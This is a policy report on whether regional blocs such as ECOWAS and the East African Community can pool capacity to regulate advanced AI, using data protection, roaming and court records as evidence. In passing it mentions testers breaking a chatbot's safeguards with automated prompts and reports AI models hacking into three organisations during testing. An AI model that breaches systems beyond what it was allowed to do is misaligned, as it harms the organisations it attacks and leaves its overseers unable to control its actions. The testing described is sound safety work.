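# Regional economic blocs as regulators of advanced AI for low-capacity states

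## What regulating advanced AI requires and what small administrations lack

Regional economic blocs, such as the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) and South America's Mercosur, are treaty organisations that neighbouring states form to integrate their economies. Most started with tariffs and the movement of goods. Many later took up telecoms, electronic commerce and data protection, and in the last few years some have begun to write texts on artificial intelligence.

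Members of regional economic blocs increasingly use advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the frontier of ability and the products that firms build on them. The companies that develop the models (model providers) are mostly in the United States and China, while the organisations that use them (deployers), such as banks, hospitals and ministries, are everywhere. A government in Togo or Laos therefore has to supervise a product that engineers abroad designed and keep changing, often with nobody on its staff who could examine it. Pooling effort with neighbouring countries looks like the natural remedy, though how much it helps depends on the part of regulation involved. *AI governance in Africa*, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) account of a workshop that brought officials from 12 countries to Nairobi in March 2026, recommends pooling as an answer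 to small scale.

### The four jobs

An AI regulator has to find out what a model does, set duties, enforce them, and bargain with providers abroad. These jobs need different staff, different legal powers and very different budgets.

Small administrations most obviously lack the capacity to find out whether an AI model is dangerous. A regulator can test the model, read the provider's documents, or wait for reports that something has gone wrong. Testing costs the most. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known public testing body, has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its testers send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards fail, which took about six hours with OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according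 to DSIT, its parent ministry. Non-senior staff earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), and many of the institute's employees turned down far more from AI companies.

The National Information Technologies Authority's *Vote Performance Report* lists a 2024/25 budget line of 78 million shillings, roughly $21,000, for Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office. A British AI tester at the top of the pay scale earns about nine times that amount. The budget line probably excludes salaries, which the parent agency seems to pay centrally, but the agency still called the money inadequate to make the office fully operational.

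Reading documents takes fewer resources than testing models, but the regulator needs a right to demand the documents. The British institute has no regulatory power and does not learn how companies train their leading models. Incident reports take the fewest resources, but they depend on someone disclosing the incident. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). If the victim were a bank in Freetown, Sierra Leone's authorities would also rely on the company to disclose the incident, unless their law made reporting compulsory and the foreign provider obeyed it.

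Setting legal duties takes lawyers, some technical advice and legislative time, but little money, because states can borrow text from existing laws. CIPIT's *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026), a mapping by a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, counts 44 African countries with data protection laws. AI legislation is much rarer. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) describe African AI governance as consisting mainly of strategies, which are non-binding long-term plans, and found only Ethiopia and Morocco preparing bills.

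When a government sets duties for AI companies, writing the technical standards that define "safe enough" takes more resources than writing the statute. Even the European Union has fallen behind on these standards. Its AI Act was to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a proposal to delay that date because the standards might not be ready, and the EU has since moved it to December 2027.

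Enforcing rules on advanced AI requires legal power over the company and enough staff to use it. The EU now has the power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Whether it has enough staff is less clear. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Commission's AI Office had more than 140 people before that date, over 40 of them in its safety unit. It is adding 38 more. But Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that about 35 work on enforcement. The office's job postings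 offer between $55,000 and $120,000, far less than the seven-figure packages at leading AI companies, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

Kenya has one of the stronger data protection authorities in Africa. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner* lists an allocation of 860.3 million Kenyan shillings (about $6.7 million) for the year to June 2025. That is two thirds of the roughly $10 million that the US government's AI testing centre is due to receive this year. The Kenyan office spends its money on work other than AI testing, including registering 6,965 data handlers, opening regional offices, running roadshows and handling 2,071 complaints. It carried out 46 audits and collected 754,454 shillings (under $6,000) in fines and penalties. The auditor counted two employees as about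 2% of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100, and the office worries about losing staff to industry. It also lists among its obstacles the reluctance of "data superpowers" such as Facebook to follow its rules.

Small offices can still act against large companies. In July 2025, Uganda's data protection office found Google in breach of the country's data protection law and gave it 30 days to register (Kasule and Odeng, 2025, *Google declared in breach of Uganda’s data protection laws*). Four citizens had complained, and the office had to interpret a statute but did not have to examine a Google system and measure what it did.

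Bargaining with foreign providers takes the fewest people. A handful of officials who understand the product and have authority to commit their government may be enough, but they need something the provider wants or fears losing. Britain got its access by agreement, and in April 2026 its institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. The OECD found that African governments have few levers over systems that companies build and run elsewhere. It names taxes on local revenue and conditions for market access, and calls both partial. Diplomatic position also helps. Yilma and Wodajo argue that the African Union adopted its continental AI strategy in 2024 mainly as an advocacy text for negotiations at the United Nations, which is bargaining of a sort, though with other governments rather than companies.

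### What counts as low capacity

A low-capacity state is one whose regulators lack the staff, money, technical skill or legal reach to supervise large foreign technology companies. Lacking any one of these is enough. Kenya has staff and money but still struggles with legal reach, while Uganda ruled against Google despite having a very small budget.

No single index measures a country's capacity to regulate advanced AI, but several facts can stand in for one. The first is whether the country has a data protection law and an authority that actually operates. CIPIT found 37 operating authorities in Africa, where 44 countries have such laws, so at least seven countries have a law but no working regulator. The second is how much the authority spends, and on what. Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022) described new regulators with "small budgets and skeleton staff", many of them inside the ministries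 they were supposed to check. IAPP's *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa* adds that people who know both AI and data protection are the scarcest. The third is the supply of skills outside the regulator. Naimanye (2025), in *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage as Digital Transformation Accelerates*, reports a November 2025 estimate by Uganda's data protection office that only 10% of those handling personal information had specialised training. Such a shortage makes it hard for a regulator to hire qualified staff.

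The last measure, what happens when a foreign company refuses to comply, is probably the most informative and the hardest to quantify.

### The five blocs

The table gives the five blocs as they stood in late 2026. Population and GDP are rounded, for about 2024.

| Bloc | Members | Population | GDP | Main organs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOWAS | Benin, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Nigeria, Senegal, Sierra Leone, Togo | 375 million | $0.5 trillion | Authority of Heads of State, Council of Ministers, Commission, Parliament, Court of Justice |
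| East African Community (EAC) | Burundi, DR Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Somalia, South Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda | 345 million | $0.35 trillion | Summit, Council of Ministers, Secretariat, Legislative Assembly, Court of Justice |
| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | 690 million | $4 trillion | Summit, Coordinating Council, Community Councils, Secretariat |
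| Mercosur | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay | 280 million | $3 trillion | Common Market Council, Common Market Group, Trade Commission, Secretariat, Permanent Review Tribunal |
| Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 60 million | $2.3 trillion | Supreme Council, Ministerial Council, Secretariat General |

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025, Timor-Leste joined ASEAN that October, and Mercosur suspended Venezuela in 2017.

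The Gulf states, whose output per person is more than twenty times that of ECOWAS, serve here as a contrast. If a rich bloc also fails to build a common regulator, poverty cannot be the only reason that poorer blocs fail.

For the other four, the United Nations list of least developed countries is a rough first guide to which members have low capacity. The ECOWAS members on it are Benin, Gambia, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Senegal, Sierra Leone and Togo. Cabo Verde is better off but should be added because it has only about half a million people. In the EAC, the list covers every member except Kenya. In ASEAN, it covers Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste, along with Laos, which was due to leave the list in November 2026. No Mercosur state is on it, but Bolivia and Paraguay come closest to low capacity there.

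This classification is crude and misplaces some countries. Rwanda and Senegal are on the list, although they adopted AI strategies two or three years before Kenya and Nigeria did. Nigeria is not on it, although someone sued its government for failing to fund the data protection authority. Nigeria, Ghana, Côte d'Ivoire and Kenya belong somewhere in the middle, since they can process complaints and issue orders but are nowhere near able to test a frontier model.

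### How a regional text takes effect

A bloc can issue four kinds of text, and the difference between them decides a good deal of what follows.

A directly binding act has legal force without further national consent, but not all such acts bind companies as EU regulations do. The ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection of 2010 binds only governments. King'ori, in *RECs*, a 2024 review of African data protection for the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that a member state that breaches the act can be taken to the ECOWAS Court of Justice, while each state must set up its own authority to deal with companies.

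A treaty that needs ratification binds only the states that complete their own approval procedure, and usually only once enough of them have done so. The African Union adopted its Malabo Convention on cyber security and personal data in 2014, but it did not come into force until June 2023.

Even after a bloc adopts a rule that needs incorporation, the rule has no effect inside a member country until a national statute or decree repeats it. Mercosur works this way, and a rule takes effect between its members only when all of them have incorporated it.

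Soft law covers guides, model laws and declarations that states endorse without legal obligation. The EAC's 2010 cyberlaw framework, for example, was explicitly not even a model law, and it left the details to national governments.

In practice the four kinds differ less than their names suggest, because the treaty that organises Africa's regional communities requires national authorities to transpose and enforce common policy through their own administrations, whatever the form of the text. King'ori calls the ECOWAS act mandatory "in theory".

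### The arguments for and against the regional level

The best argument for regulating at the regional level is that states could share experts. A testing centre on the scale of the American one, at $10 million a year, would cost each of the eight EAC states $1.25 million if they split the bill equally. That is less than a fifth of what Kenya's data protection office already costs, but about sixty times the budget line of Uganda's, so equal shares would not work and Kenya or a donor would have to pay more. Still, the eight states could afford the centre together, though Burundi plainly could not alone. Specialists might also stay longer in a regional body with several colleagues and steady work than in a ministry where they are the only specialist.

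A larger market also helps, because a provider willing to lose one small country may be reluctant to lose a dozen. Common rules reduce work for both sides, since the provider prepares one set of documents and a ministry with two lawyers need not draft its own statute. King’ori gives predictability for companies as one purpose of harmonisation, which means bringing national laws together through a common text.

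However, regional blocs are slow to regulate. The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force after its adoption, and ECOWAS has not updated its data protection act since 2010. If AI rules took as long, the technology would have changed by the time the rules took effect.

Regional agreements also tend to be limited to what the least willing or least able member can accept. The EAC framework contains only minimum obligations for those who handle data. Its drafters advised governments to first weigh the cost of a data protection authority and to follow international best practice, without specifying what that was. A stricter text would have created duties that nobody could enforce, so this approach was arguably a realistic response to the members' budgets, though it can also be read as weakness.

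The hardest objection to answer seems to be that enforcement stays with national bodies. Better regional rules do not fund a national authority that has no money. The same is partly true in Europe, where the AI Office shares enforcement of the rules on banned practices and transparency with national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that results will depend on member states giving those authorities adequate resources. A regional office would also recruit from the same tiny group of specialists as the national offices, which could weaken the national offices.

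These objections apply more strongly to some of the four jobs than to others. A shared laboratory needs a budget and a few willing governments, but it can work without a common statute, and reluctant members can stay out. Common duties and common enforcement require those members to take part.

### Why data protection and telecoms are fair tests

AI rules in the five blocs are too new to have much of a record, so the evidence has to come from related fields. Data protection is the closest, because the same governments deal with many of the same foreign companies and the same officials often become responsible for AI. Blocs have also worked on it long enough for their results to be judged, since ECOWAS members agreed in 2008 to adopt privacy laws. Brookings (2024) treats data protection law as the foundation on which African states could build AI regulation, as the EU did.

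In telecoms, governments had to acquire engineering expertise, and blocs tried to align prices and licences across borders. In sub-Saharan Africa, the International Telecommunication Union used EU money from 2008 to run a project on the region's telecoms rules, which also produced model data protection laws.

Neither data protection nor telecoms matches AI exactly. A data protection officer can usually establish a breach from contracts, registers and correspondence, but an AI regulator has to run experiments to find out whether a model will help a user attack a power grid, and repeat them when the provider releases a new version. Telecoms operators own masts and need radio spectrum, so a government can punish one by withdrawing its licence, but a model provider may have no office, equipment or licence in the country. If it publishes a model for anyone to download, the model may soon be impossible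 to withdraw.

A bloc's record in telecoms, where regulators could threaten an operator's licence, probably overstates what it can do about AI. If it could not get data protection rules applied, when the main evidence was paperwork, AI rules of the same type seem unlikely to fare better. However, governments sometimes find money for AI that they never found for privacy. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within months of a meeting between the prime minister and the heads of three AI companies. The same could happen in Abuja or Jakarta, even if their records on data protection gave no reason to expect it.

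## ECOWAS: binding acts that depend on national enforcement

ECOWAS adopted a binding act on personal data in February 2010, and none of the other four blocs has had one for as long. West Africa is therefore the longest-running test of whether regional law can make up for weak national regulators. The act has probably helped some governments draft their own statutes, but it could not give any of them a working regulator. The bloc's telecoms rules and court also depend on national governments for enforcement.

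### How a Supplementary Act becomes law

ECOWAS (2006) reorganised its legal texts through a protocol amending its treaty. The strongest are Supplementary Acts, which the Authority of Heads of State and Government adopts and annexes to the treaty. The Council of Ministers enacts regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and directives, which set a goal and let each government choose how to meet it. Recommendations and opinions are not binding. The Commission, the bloc's executive, proposes texts and writes detailed rules for carrying out Council acts, but it cannot adopt Supplementary Acts.

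The data protection act followed the usual procedure. The ECOWAS Parliament gave its opinion in May 2009, the Council of Ministers recommended a text that November, and the summit signed it in Abuja on 16 February 2010. The protocol allows adoption by unanimity, consensus or a two-thirds majority, but does not specify when each applies. After signature, the Commission has 30 days to publish an act in the bloc's official journal, and every government must publish it in its national gazette within the same period.

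Under the protocol, an act takes effect on the date it specifies, after the Commission has published it. The data protection act has a stricter clause, under which it enters into force on publication in both the official journal and the gazette of each member state (ECOWAS, 2010). Read literally, that clause would have let a single government hold up the act by never publishing it in its gazette. King'ori nonetheless treats the act as binding.

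Supplementary Acts bind governments and ECOWAS institutions, and the protocol makes them "directly applicable" in member states, so a citizen should be able to cite one before a national judge. But Nigeria's constitution gives a treaty the force of law only after the National Assembly has enacted it, which makes direct application doubtful in a country with about three fifths of the bloc's people. The data protection act also mostly requires governments to set up an institution, which a judge cannot do for them.

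### What the 2010 act requires

Each government must create a legal framework for privacy, set up an independent data protection authority and fund it. Article 14 softens the duty to set up an authority by adding that a state without one "shall be encouraged" to establish it. The article on funding sets no minimum.

The act is also meant to apply, through the national authorities, to anyone who handles personal data in the region. A company must declare its processing to the authority, and it needs permission to use biometric data, national identity numbers or combined files. It must have the person's consent or another legal ground, such as a contract. It may send data outside ECOWAS only to a country that protects privacy adequately, and it must inform the authority first. King'ori found that governments have struggled to enforce such limits on transfers, partly because the regional texts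 do not set out the legal procedure in detail.

An authority can inspect a company, warn it, order it to stop and, in an emergency, suspend the processing. If the company ignores a formal notice, the authority can fine it or withdraw its authorisation, temporarily or permanently. The act does not set an amount for the fine, and withdrawal would have little effect on a foreign company that never applied for authorisation.

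One article applies directly to AI. It bars any decision with legal effect on a person that is based solely on automated processing that profiles them or evaluates their personality, and it bars courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on such processing. A ministry that relied on a model alone to decide who keeps a welfare payment would probably break this rule. The model's developer would not, unless it also handled personal data in the region. The act does not address whether the model itself is dangerous.

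ECOWAS has no regional regulator to step in when a national one fails to act, according to DataGuidance's *African Bodies*. Agelebe (2020), in *Implementation of the ECOWAS Supplementary Act on Personal Data Protection*, compared the act with Europe's data protection regulation and concluded that ECOWAS has the outlook of a supranational community but lacks the institutions to make its laws enforceable. Agelebe still considered the text a model for the region, and I think that is about right for its drafting.

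### Which members followed

In February 2024, King'ori found that 11 of the 15 ECOWAS members at the time had a data protection law. The table adds the year of each country's first statute.

| Country | First data protection law | Years after the 2010 act |
|---|---|---|
| Cabo Verde | 2001 | already had one |
| Burkina Faso (left in 2025) | 2004 | already had one |
| Senegal | 2008 | already had one |
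| Benin | 2009 | already had one |
| Ghana | 2012 | 2 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2013 | 3 |
| Mali (left in 2025) | 2013 | 3 |
| Guinea | 2016 | 6 |
| Niger (left in 2025) | 2017 | 7 |
| Togo | 2019 | 9 |
| Nigeria | 2023 | 13 |
| Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Sierra Leone | none by February 2024 | more than 14 |

Eleven members had no law when the heads of state signed the act. Togo was the sixth of them to pass one, so the median delay was about nine years. It is hard to tell how far the act caused these laws, because four other members had legislated before it existed, and by 2014 governments could also borrow from the African Union's text or from Europe. King'ori argues that members hampered harmonisation by keeping authority for themselves in their national laws, outside the regional framework.

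The four countries without a law in 2024 are all on the United Nations list of least developed countries, so the act had the least effect where governments had the least capacity. Resources are not the only factor, since Nigeria, the bloc's largest economy, took longer to pass one than Togo or Guinea.

Some members passed laws years before they had an authority to enforce them. Senegal passed its law in 2008, but its commission started work only around 2014. Cabo Verde's authority began around 2015, some 14 years after the law, while Ghana's took about two years. Côte d'Ivoire avoided most of the delay by giving the job to its existing telecoms regulator, a sensible choice for a state with few specialists. At least six of the eight remaining members with laws now have an operating authority (Benin, Cabo Verde, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal).

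Nigeria's commission has been the most forceful. It fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira (roughly $350,000) in 2024 and the South African pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira in 2025. Both companies have offices and customers' money in Nigeria, which makes a fine much easier to collect, though Nigeria has also fined Meta. By contrast, DataGuidance described Burkina Faso's authority, one of the oldest in the region, as able to prosecute breaches but not particularly active. The regulators seem to know they are weak. When authorities from 24 African countries met in Abidjan to adopt a roadmap for 2026 to 2030, they called for stronger national authorities and stricter compliance by companies and public bodies, according to We Are Tech Africa's *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity*.

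### The Malabo Convention as a comparison

The African Union began work on its Malabo Convention in 2009, while ECOWAS was finishing its own act. King'ori finds that the convention's data protection principles resemble the ECOWAS wording more than that of any other regional text. Unlike the ECOWAS act, the convention needed 15 ratifications to become binding. Collecting them took nine years after its adoption in 2014, and ECOWAS members supplied seven of them.

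The ECOWAS route avoided that nine-year delay. It also covered every member, including governments that might never have ratified a treaty, and let citizens bring complaints to a court. The African Union convention has no central enforcement body. King'ori points out that it defines neither biometric data nor profiling, although many African governments were running digital identity systems by the time it took effect. The African Union was already looking for consultants to review the convention in June 2022, a year before it came into force.

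The advantage of a binding act is smaller, however, when measured by national laws. The typical ECOWAS member without a law took about nine years to pass one under a binding act, roughly as long as the Malabo Convention waited for ratifications. Nigeria enacted its law in June 2023, the same month the convention took effect. A binding act removes the wait for ratification, but not the wait for a national law and a funded authority, which has been longer for Sierra Leone and Liberia.

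The binding act may prove more useful when it needs revision. Any member, the Council or the Commission can propose a change, governments get three months to comment, and the summit can then adopt it without new ratifications. But ECOWAS experts did not begin reviewing a new draft until 2024. ECOWAS's *Member States Experts Validate the Revised Supplementary Act A/SA.1/01/10* (2024) records that they approved it in Accra that November, with European Union and German support. The summit adopted it on 19 July 2026. Two years is fairly quick for a regional text, but the bloc depended on outside money for the revision.

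### Telecoms rules and the roaming regulation

Three years before the data protection act, ECOWAS (2007) adopted a framework act for telecoms and five companion acts on interconnection between networks, the legal regime for operators, numbering, radio spectrum and universal service. These acts also assigned the work of applying them to national regulators. Council of Europe (2017) slides on the bloc's cyber texts list "domestication", or turning regional texts into national law, first among the challenges.

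Roaming is a better test because the bloc used a regulation, which is supposed to apply in every member state without national legislation. The Council of Ministers adopted the regulation on 16 December 2017 to lower roaming charges, which travellers pay to use their phones on foreign networks (ECOWAS, 2020). By March 2019 the Commission was already gathering experts to revise the action plan and speed up implementation, and ECOWAS (2020) urged members to apply the regulation.

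In October 2023 the national regulators met in Abuja and, according to ECOWAS (2023), reaffirmed that they would apply the regulation through bilateral agreements. Pairs of countries would negotiate what the regulation already required of all of them, and the Commission would keep a collection of their agreements for others to copy. A year later ECOWAS (2024) reported much lower prices among six countries (Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Togo, Benin, Burkina Faso and Mali), and Cabo Verde's operators had brought their prices into line. Gambia and Sierra Leone were still preparing. When the Commission reviewed the regulation in February 2026, more than eight years after its adoption, ECOWAS (2026) reported that over half of the members had at least one bilateral agreement. This is a weak measure of progress, since a country with one agreement may still have none with ten other members.

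Ministers reviewed roaming again in Freetown on 27 March 2026, and the commissioner who addressed them listed bilateral agreements among the region's achievements (ECOWAS, 2026). The ECOWAS Parliament backed a new draft regulation in May (allAfrica, *Ecowas Parliament Endorses Eliminating Roaming Charges*, 2026), and the July summit welcomed the Council's adoption of a text on roaming.

Part of the delay is technical and would have happened even under a stronger legal text. Operators have to sign contracts with one another, build links between their networks and guard against fraud. Central African regulators, who also missed a deadline, blamed slow tariff negotiations, missing direct links between operators and the difficulty of telling roaming traffic from ordinary international calls, according to Lawyard. AI rules would need similar cooperation, such as sharing test results or agreeing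 on what counts as a serious incident.

The bilateral approach did make calls cheaper, though, and it let willing countries go ahead. Nobody has found a similar approach for air travel. The heads of state decided that members should abolish certain taxes on air transport, and ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2026) from the July summit congratulates Côte d'Ivoire on being the only member to have done so.

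### The ECOWAS Court

The strongest argument for a binding act is that individuals and organisations, not only governments, can take complaints to the Court of Justice. Since 2005 they have been able to bring human rights claims against member states without first going through national courts.

Several of these claims have concerned the internet. Togo cut off access during protests in September 2017, and Amnesty International Togo sued with other groups and a journalist. In June 2020 the Court found that the shutdown had violated freedom of expression because no national law provided for it, and awarded the applicants 2 million CFA francs, about $3,500. Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021 after the company deleted a post by President Buhari. The Court quickly ordered the government not to prosecute people for using the service while the case went on. It held the suspension unlawful in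 July 2022, six months after Nigeria had lifted it.

The defendant in each case was a state. In litigation over oil pollution in the Niger Delta, the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the oil companies, but in 2012 it held Nigeria responsible for failing to regulate them. Someone in Freetown harmed by an AI product could perhaps use the same argument against Sierra Leone, but could not sue the model's developer in the ECOWAS Court.

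Governments also fail to comply with most of the Court's judgments. The Court's president, Ricardo Gonçalves, put the compliance rate at 22% in June 2025 (Olayemi, *ECOWAS Court seeks regional cooperation to enforce judgments*) and at about 30% at the opening of the 2025/2026 legal year (APA News, *ECOWAS Court urges member states to enforce court's judgments*). The share of unenforced judgments in Nnochiri (2026), *Nigeria, others ignore our judgment, ECOWAS Court laments*, implies a rate of 20% by February 2026. The three figures probably differ because of how the Court counted, since governments are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in eight months.

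Plaintiffs have brought 128 cases against Nigeria at the ECOWAS Court, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Implemented Only 10 of 66 Cases Passed in 25 Years*. The Court has closed 66 of them, and Nigeria has carried out 10 judgments and left 52 pending. The headline is wrong, because the 10 are not part of the 66. Nigeria has carried out about one in six of the 62 judgments that called for action.

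Arise News' *Nigeria, ECOWAS Court Push Reforms, Measures to Strengthen Enforcement of Regional Judgments* reports that Nigeria's attorney-general, Lateef Fagbemi, said the ECOWAS Court has no direct enforcement powers and relies on goodwill. He also blamed tight budgets and weak coordination. There is also a legal gap, because Nigeria's statutes for registering foreign judgments were written for the courts of foreign states. *Recognition and Enforcement of International Judgments in Nigeria* explains that a court created by treaty does not fit that description.

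Each member is supposed to name a national authority to carry out the ECOWAS Court's judgments. Dankwah (2026), in *ECOWAS Court seeks stronger compliance with judgments*, reports that authorities from eight countries met in Cotonou in June 2026 to agree on a common framework, and that some members had yet to name an authority.

Compliance rates may understate the Court's influence. Okafor (2022) calls mapping compliance an important but partial approach, and cites the view that a court with a low compliance rate can still be effective if it changes how states behave. In 2020, for example, the Court ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend a vague offence in its cybercrime law, and the government narrowed the offence, though only in 2024.

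### What the three withdrawals changed

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military governments, announced in January 2024 that they would leave ECOWAS, and their departure became official a year later. The bloc lost about 75 million people, a sixth of its population. All three countries still had national data protection laws, but they no longer had a regional obligation to maintain them, and their citizens could no longer take their governments to the ECOWAS Court over new violations.

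The departure also left it unclear how the 2010 act treats data transfers to the three countries, which stayed in UEMOA, the monetary union whose members share the CFA franc. One article extends the act to any processing in an ECOWAS or UEMOA country, and another calls for companies to declare transfers to countries outside both groups. But the article that restricts transfers refers only to ECOWAS. A company in Abidjan that sends customer records to Ouagadougou is therefore sending them to an outside country under the restriction, but not under the declaration rule.

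Bilateral agreements have survived better. Senegal launched free roaming with Mali in March 2026, 14 months after Mali left ECOWAS, in the same package as Benin, Gambia and Togo. But the July summit insisted that ECOWAS would negotiate with the three departed states only as a group, and told members to avoid separate deals that threaten its cohesion. It is unclear whether a roaming agreement would count as such a deal. If it did, the instruction would rule out the one method that has made the roaming regulation work.

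### Where ECOWAS stands on AI

ECOWAS has no AI act. The ECOWAS Parliament's Speaker, Hadja Memounatou Ibrahima, has asked for a community legal framework, according to The Standard's *West Africa's AI future*. At a three-day dialogue in Lagos in January 2026, officials, companies and civil society groups agreed that the region needs a common approach to AI governance. Biometric Update's *ECOWAS reflects on common approach to AI adoption, governance* reports that the organisers planned to send the recommendations to the bloc's main decision-making body.

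The closest thing to a deadline is a soft-law commitment by a wider group than ECOWAS. Digital ministers from West and Central Africa signed the World Bank's *Cotonou Declaration* (2025) on 18 November 2025 and committed to adopting harmonised frameworks for cybersecurity, data governance and AI by 2028. They also promised harmonised roaming tariffs by then, along with three working regional centres of excellence in AI, a public dashboard and an annual progress review.

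ECOWAS has made progress on some related texts. The ministers who met in Freetown in March 2026 considered updated frameworks on data protection and cybersecurity. In July the summit adopted the revised data protection act, approved a regional mechanism for coordinating cybersecurity, and welcomed Council texts on cybersecurity, open data, electronic communications and digital governance. The summit's communiqué does not mention an AI text.

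The revised act could still affect AI companies. Lukanda (2026), in *ECOWAS Strengthens Its Data Protection Framework*, a lawyer's guide for businesses, describes more independent authorities, duties to report data breaches, and stricter safeguards for sending personal data outside Africa. The safeguards may matter most, because a bank in Accra that uses an American chatbot can send customers' details abroad with every prompt. Lukanda expects national implementation to follow, the stage at which the 2010 act slowed down.

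If ECOWAS started drafting an AI act now and moved as fast as it did on the data protection texts, the heads of state would sign it around the end of 2028, and half of the members without a law would have one around 2037. The process may well go faster, because several countries now have authorities that did not exist in 2010. The centres of excellence could come sooner still because they need no national statutes, but they do need money, and at the July summit the heads of state were still urging members to pay their arrears on the levy that funds the bloc.

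## East African Community: voluntary guidance, national laws and a shared roaming area

The East African Community (EAC) can pass laws that apply in every member state without separate national statutes, something ECOWAS has struggled to do. The EAC has rarely used that power for digital policy. Its ministers approved recommendations on cyberlaw in 2010, and four governments later wrote data protection laws that draw more on European law than on those recommendations. The bloc had more success with a cap on the price of phone calls, although only some members applied it.

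### How the Community makes law

A binding East African law starts as a bill in the East African Legislative Assembly, whose members the national parliaments elect. After the Assembly passes a bill, every head of state must assent to it, and if one of them refuses twice, the bill lapses. The treaty that founded the East African Community (1999) lets the heads of state delegate some of their functions, but not the power to assent to bills. An Act needed the assent of three presidents in the Community's early years (East African Community, 2004) and now needs eight.

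An Act of the Community has considerable force once all the heads of state have signed it. Article 8 of the treaty gives Community laws precedence over similar national ones on matters that concern the treaty's implementation, and members wrote this into their own law. Kenya's *Treaty for the Establishment of the East African Community Act* (2000) and Tanzania's Act of the same name each contain a section that gives Community Acts the force of law. Kenyan judges therefore avoid the problem that Nigerian judges face with ECOWAS texts. The Community has used Acts for customs procedure and for competition, which now has its own regional authority.

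The Council of Ministers can act more quickly by issuing regulations, directives and decisions, which bind governments and do not need to go through the Assembly. Sectoral councils, made up of the ministers for a particular subject, can make decisions in the Council's name.

Anyone who lives in a member state can ask the East African Court of Justice to rule on whether a government has broken the treaty. In 2019, the court found that parts of Tanzania's Media Services Act broke it. Plaintiffs have only two months to sue and cannot sue private companies there. allAfrica's *Funding, Compliance With Court Decisions Among Key Challenges* (2026) reports that Rwanda's justice minister proposed extending the limit to six months at the court's 25th anniversary in November 2026. The minister added that a government sometimes does not know it has lost, because its lawyers travel to the court and nobody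 tracks the result.

Uganda's minister for the Community, Rebecca Kadaga, wants each member to name a national authority to carry out judgments, as ECOWAS members are supposed to. According to allAfrica, that arrangement has given West Africa a higher compliance rate than East Africa. Since ECOWAS governments ignore most judgments, the East African rate must be very low.

### Why the digital rules are soft

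The Community began work on cyberlaw in 2007, when its five members were at different stages of developing their own laws. By September 2008 Uganda's cabinet had approved three bills, according to the East African Community task force that drafted the regional text. A regional Act would have overridden these bills or delayed them until all five presidents agreed. The Community's recommendations let Uganda proceed with its bills and gave the other members a text to work from.

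The task force consisted of officials from the member states and the EAC Secretariat, with support from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Sectoral ministers approved the text, so it was formally a decision of the Council. But it contained only recommendations, which governments could ignore without breaking any rule. The text was weak because of its content, since ministers could have used the same procedure to adopt a directive with deadlines.

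The East African Community still works this way on digital trade. Its e-commerce strategy relies on regular meetings and a monitoring tool. The Community says members spent much of their October 2026 meeting in Dar es Salaam updating the tool's baseline data. This monitoring can show which governments are behind, but it gives nobody the power to make them catch up.

### The cyberlaw framework of 2008 to 2011

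The task force divided the work into two phases. The first covered electronic transactions, electronic signatures, data protection, consumer protection and computer crime. It put intellectual property and taxation into the second phase because they were outside its remit, and later added competition and information security. According to UNCTAD's *Cyberlaw Reform in the East African Community* (2015), the drafters completed the first phase in 2008 and the second in 2011, and ministers approved them in 2010 and 2013. Each approval took about two years, although the texts were not binding.

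The East African Community's *Framework for Cyberlaws* gave much more specific advice on computer crime than on data protection. It recommended that governments consider the wording of the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and look into joining it, and that the Secretariat consider whether the regional court could help with crimes that cross borders. On data protection, the task force mostly called for more work. The framework's annexes reproduce the cybercrime convention and a United Nations convention on electronic contracts, but no data protection text.

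Governments moved faster where they had a text to copy. Kenya added rules on electronic transactions to its communications law in 2009, and Rwanda passed a law on them in 2010, Uganda in 2011 and Tanzania in 2015. Data protection laws came much later, in 2019 in Uganda and Kenya, 2021 in Rwanda and 2022 in Tanzania. The lack of a model explains only part of the delay. A law on electronic contracts helps business and costs little to run, and a cybercrime law gives the police new powers, but a privacy law requires a new authority and restricts what ministries can do with citizens' records.

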